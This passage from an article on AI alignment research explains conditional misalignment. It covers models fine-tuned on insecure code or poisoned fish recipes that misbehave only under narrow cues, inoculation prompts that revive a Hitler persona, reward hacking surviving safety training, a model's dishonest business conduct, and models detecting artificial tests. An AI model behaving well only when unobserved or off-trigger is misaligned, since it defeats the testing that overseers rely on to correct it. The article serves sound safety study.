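| GPT-4o, insecure code, then 10,000 harmless examples | Misaligned answers | near zero | 0.41% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code requested for teaching | Misaligned answers | near zero | 7.1% |
| GPT-4.1, details from Hitler's life, with inoculation | Gives its name as Hitler | almost never | nearly 100% |

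The answers were as broadly harmful as in ordinary emergent misalignment, and were not limited to bad code. Dubiński and colleagues call this conditional misalignment. The rates in the table vary widely, and 10,000 harmless examples nearly removed the problem. The teaching requests also had a much weaker effect in GPT-4o, at 0.3%.

This can happen because adding safe examples can rule out a general rule without ruling out a conditional one. In another experiment, 20% of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were safe recipes without fish. The rule "be malicious" does not fit these data, because most of the recipes are safe, but "be malicious when fish are involved" fits them perfectly. GPT-4o trained on these data gave no misaligned answers when a user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a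 fishing trip.

The cues can be hard to guess. In the Hitler experiment, the inoculation was an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. With that instruction present, inoculated models gave their name as Hitler nearly 100% of the time, compared with 31% for models without inoculation. "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also brought the persona back at a substantial rate, although it means the opposite. With a different inoculation instruction, only prompts very close to that instruction brought the persona back. The results therefore show that unexpected cues can bring back a behaviour, but give little idea of how often this will happen.

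They also raise the possibility that inoculation works partly because the prompt changes between training and testing. A model trained with one fixed instruction may tie everything it learns to that instruction, including the wanted skill. Dubiński and colleagues cite other researchers who make this argument and who found that even irrelevant instructions weakened some learned traits. Varying the wording of an inoculation instruction often brought back both the wanted and the unwanted trait in that research. The same effect may have appeared in Tan's experiment, where inoculating GPT-4.1 against Spanish also weakened its use of capitals. This did not happen in a Qwen model.

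Changing the prompt cannot explain the whole benefit, because the meaning of the instruction also matters. Wichers and colleagues found that instructions unrelated to cheating, such as one about a programming language, worked much less well than instructions to cheat. The more strongly an instruction produced the unwanted behaviour before training, the better it tended to suppress that behaviour afterwards, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of five cases. Tan and colleagues trained a model to associate invented characters with particular traits, and an inoculation that relied on this association worked only after the model had learned it. The exact share of the benefit due to the changed prompt is unknown and seems to vary between experiments.

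Inoculation may work better in the reinforcement learning that companies use. Dubiński and colleagues report that it reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in a study by Anthropic researchers, and that the company has begun using it to train Claude. The model in that study learned from its own outputs and wrote out its reasoning, and both conditions helped in Dubiński's smaller experiments. When the inoculation instruction was repeated after training, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time if it had learned from its own outputs, and 21.6% if it had learned from another model's. In DeepSeek-V3.1, including written reasoning was associated with a fall from 18.4% to 3.1%. These smaller experiments did not include reinforcement learning, so it remains unclear how much conditional misalignment survives in a production model.

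### Removing the data

If developers can identify the data that causes a fault, they can leave it out. For Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic left out the business training that had contributed to Opus 4.7's dishonesty. That training was also meant to make the model resist exploitation by other AI agents.

A simulation called Vending-Bench 2 gives some idea of the benefits and drawbacks. A model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine business for a simulated year, finding suppliers and negotiating with them by email. It is scored on its final bank balance. Andon Labs, which runs the simulation, found no clear cases in Opus 4.8 of the troubling conduct seen in other recent models, but it fell for scams more often and negotiated worse deals.

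| Effort setting | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| High | $7,971 | $5,787 |
| Maximum | $10,937 | $2,992 |

Anthropic attributes both the better conduct and the lower earnings to leaving out that training. This is plausible, but the models differ in other ways, and comparing two finished models is weaker evidence than retraining one model with and without the data. The simulation also covers only one kind of work. Opus 4.8 did better than its predecessor on most of Anthropic's measures of honesty, but there is no way to tell how much of the improvement came from this change.

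Removing data removes constraints on the model's behaviour, including any useful ones. The business training may have been consistent with both shrewd and dishonest negotiation, much as the cheese preferences were consistent with several sets of values. Removing that training data weakens the encouragement for both. Developers could instead add examples of bargaining hard without lying, as Murray and colleagues added true claims about inventions. Anthropic says it is working on training that improves business skills while keeping the model's conduct ethical.

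### What a test on new inputs can establish

Every remedy described so far depends on tests to show whether it worked. If a model fails a test on a new kind of input, the developers know for certain that its behaviour there is wrong. What they learn from a pass depends on how they chose the inputs.

Suppose testers ask a model eight questions 100 times each and get no misaligned answers. If the true average rate were p, the probability of this result would be at most (1 − p)⁸⁰⁰. Setting that equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 0.0037, so they can be 95% confident that the rate on those eight questions is below about 0.4%. This bound does not apply when the same questions are asked in a Python template. A GPT-4o model trained on 20% insecure code could easily pass the test without the template and give misaligned answers to more than a fifth of the questions with it.

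Dubiński and colleagues describe a similar result from Anthropic's experiments with reward hacking. Safety training reduced misalignment to zero in chat tests, but in some tests where the model used tools, up to 70% of the original misalignment remained. A developer who tested only chat would have concluded that the training had worked.

Tests are most informative when the inputs differ from the training data in ways that matter in use. In Anthropic's main behavioural test of Opus 4.8, another model played the user and probed for bad behaviour in about 2,600 sessions, based on some 1,300 descriptions of situations. The company avoided reusing prompts or detailed scenarios from training, so a good result is less likely to be due to memorised answers or a rule limited to the training scenarios.

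But the tests may themselves contain cues that the situation is artificial. When asked to judge how realistic a session was, Opus 4.8 easily distinguished fully simulated sessions from real ones. The UK AI Security Institute found that the model could tell real tasks from artificial reproductions of them with 79% accuracy. A test made up entirely of artificial situations cannot distinguish a model that always behaves well from one that behaves well only when the situation looks artificial. Anthropic has some evidence against a large effect of this kind. When its researchers suppressed the model's internal representations of being tested, the model's behaviour changed only modestly. They also used sessions that continued real work, which the model was less able to recognise as tests.

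No test can cover every possible input. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ different 20-token prompts, most of them gibberish. A model usually responds similarly to similar prompts, so developers can infer something about prompts near those they tested. This inference relies on the model's inductive bias and is least reliable where a small cue changes the behaviour, as when a fishing trip replaced a road trip in the prompt. Adding questions about fishing to a test would exclude any model with that fault, but a model that misbehaves only when it writes Python would still pass.
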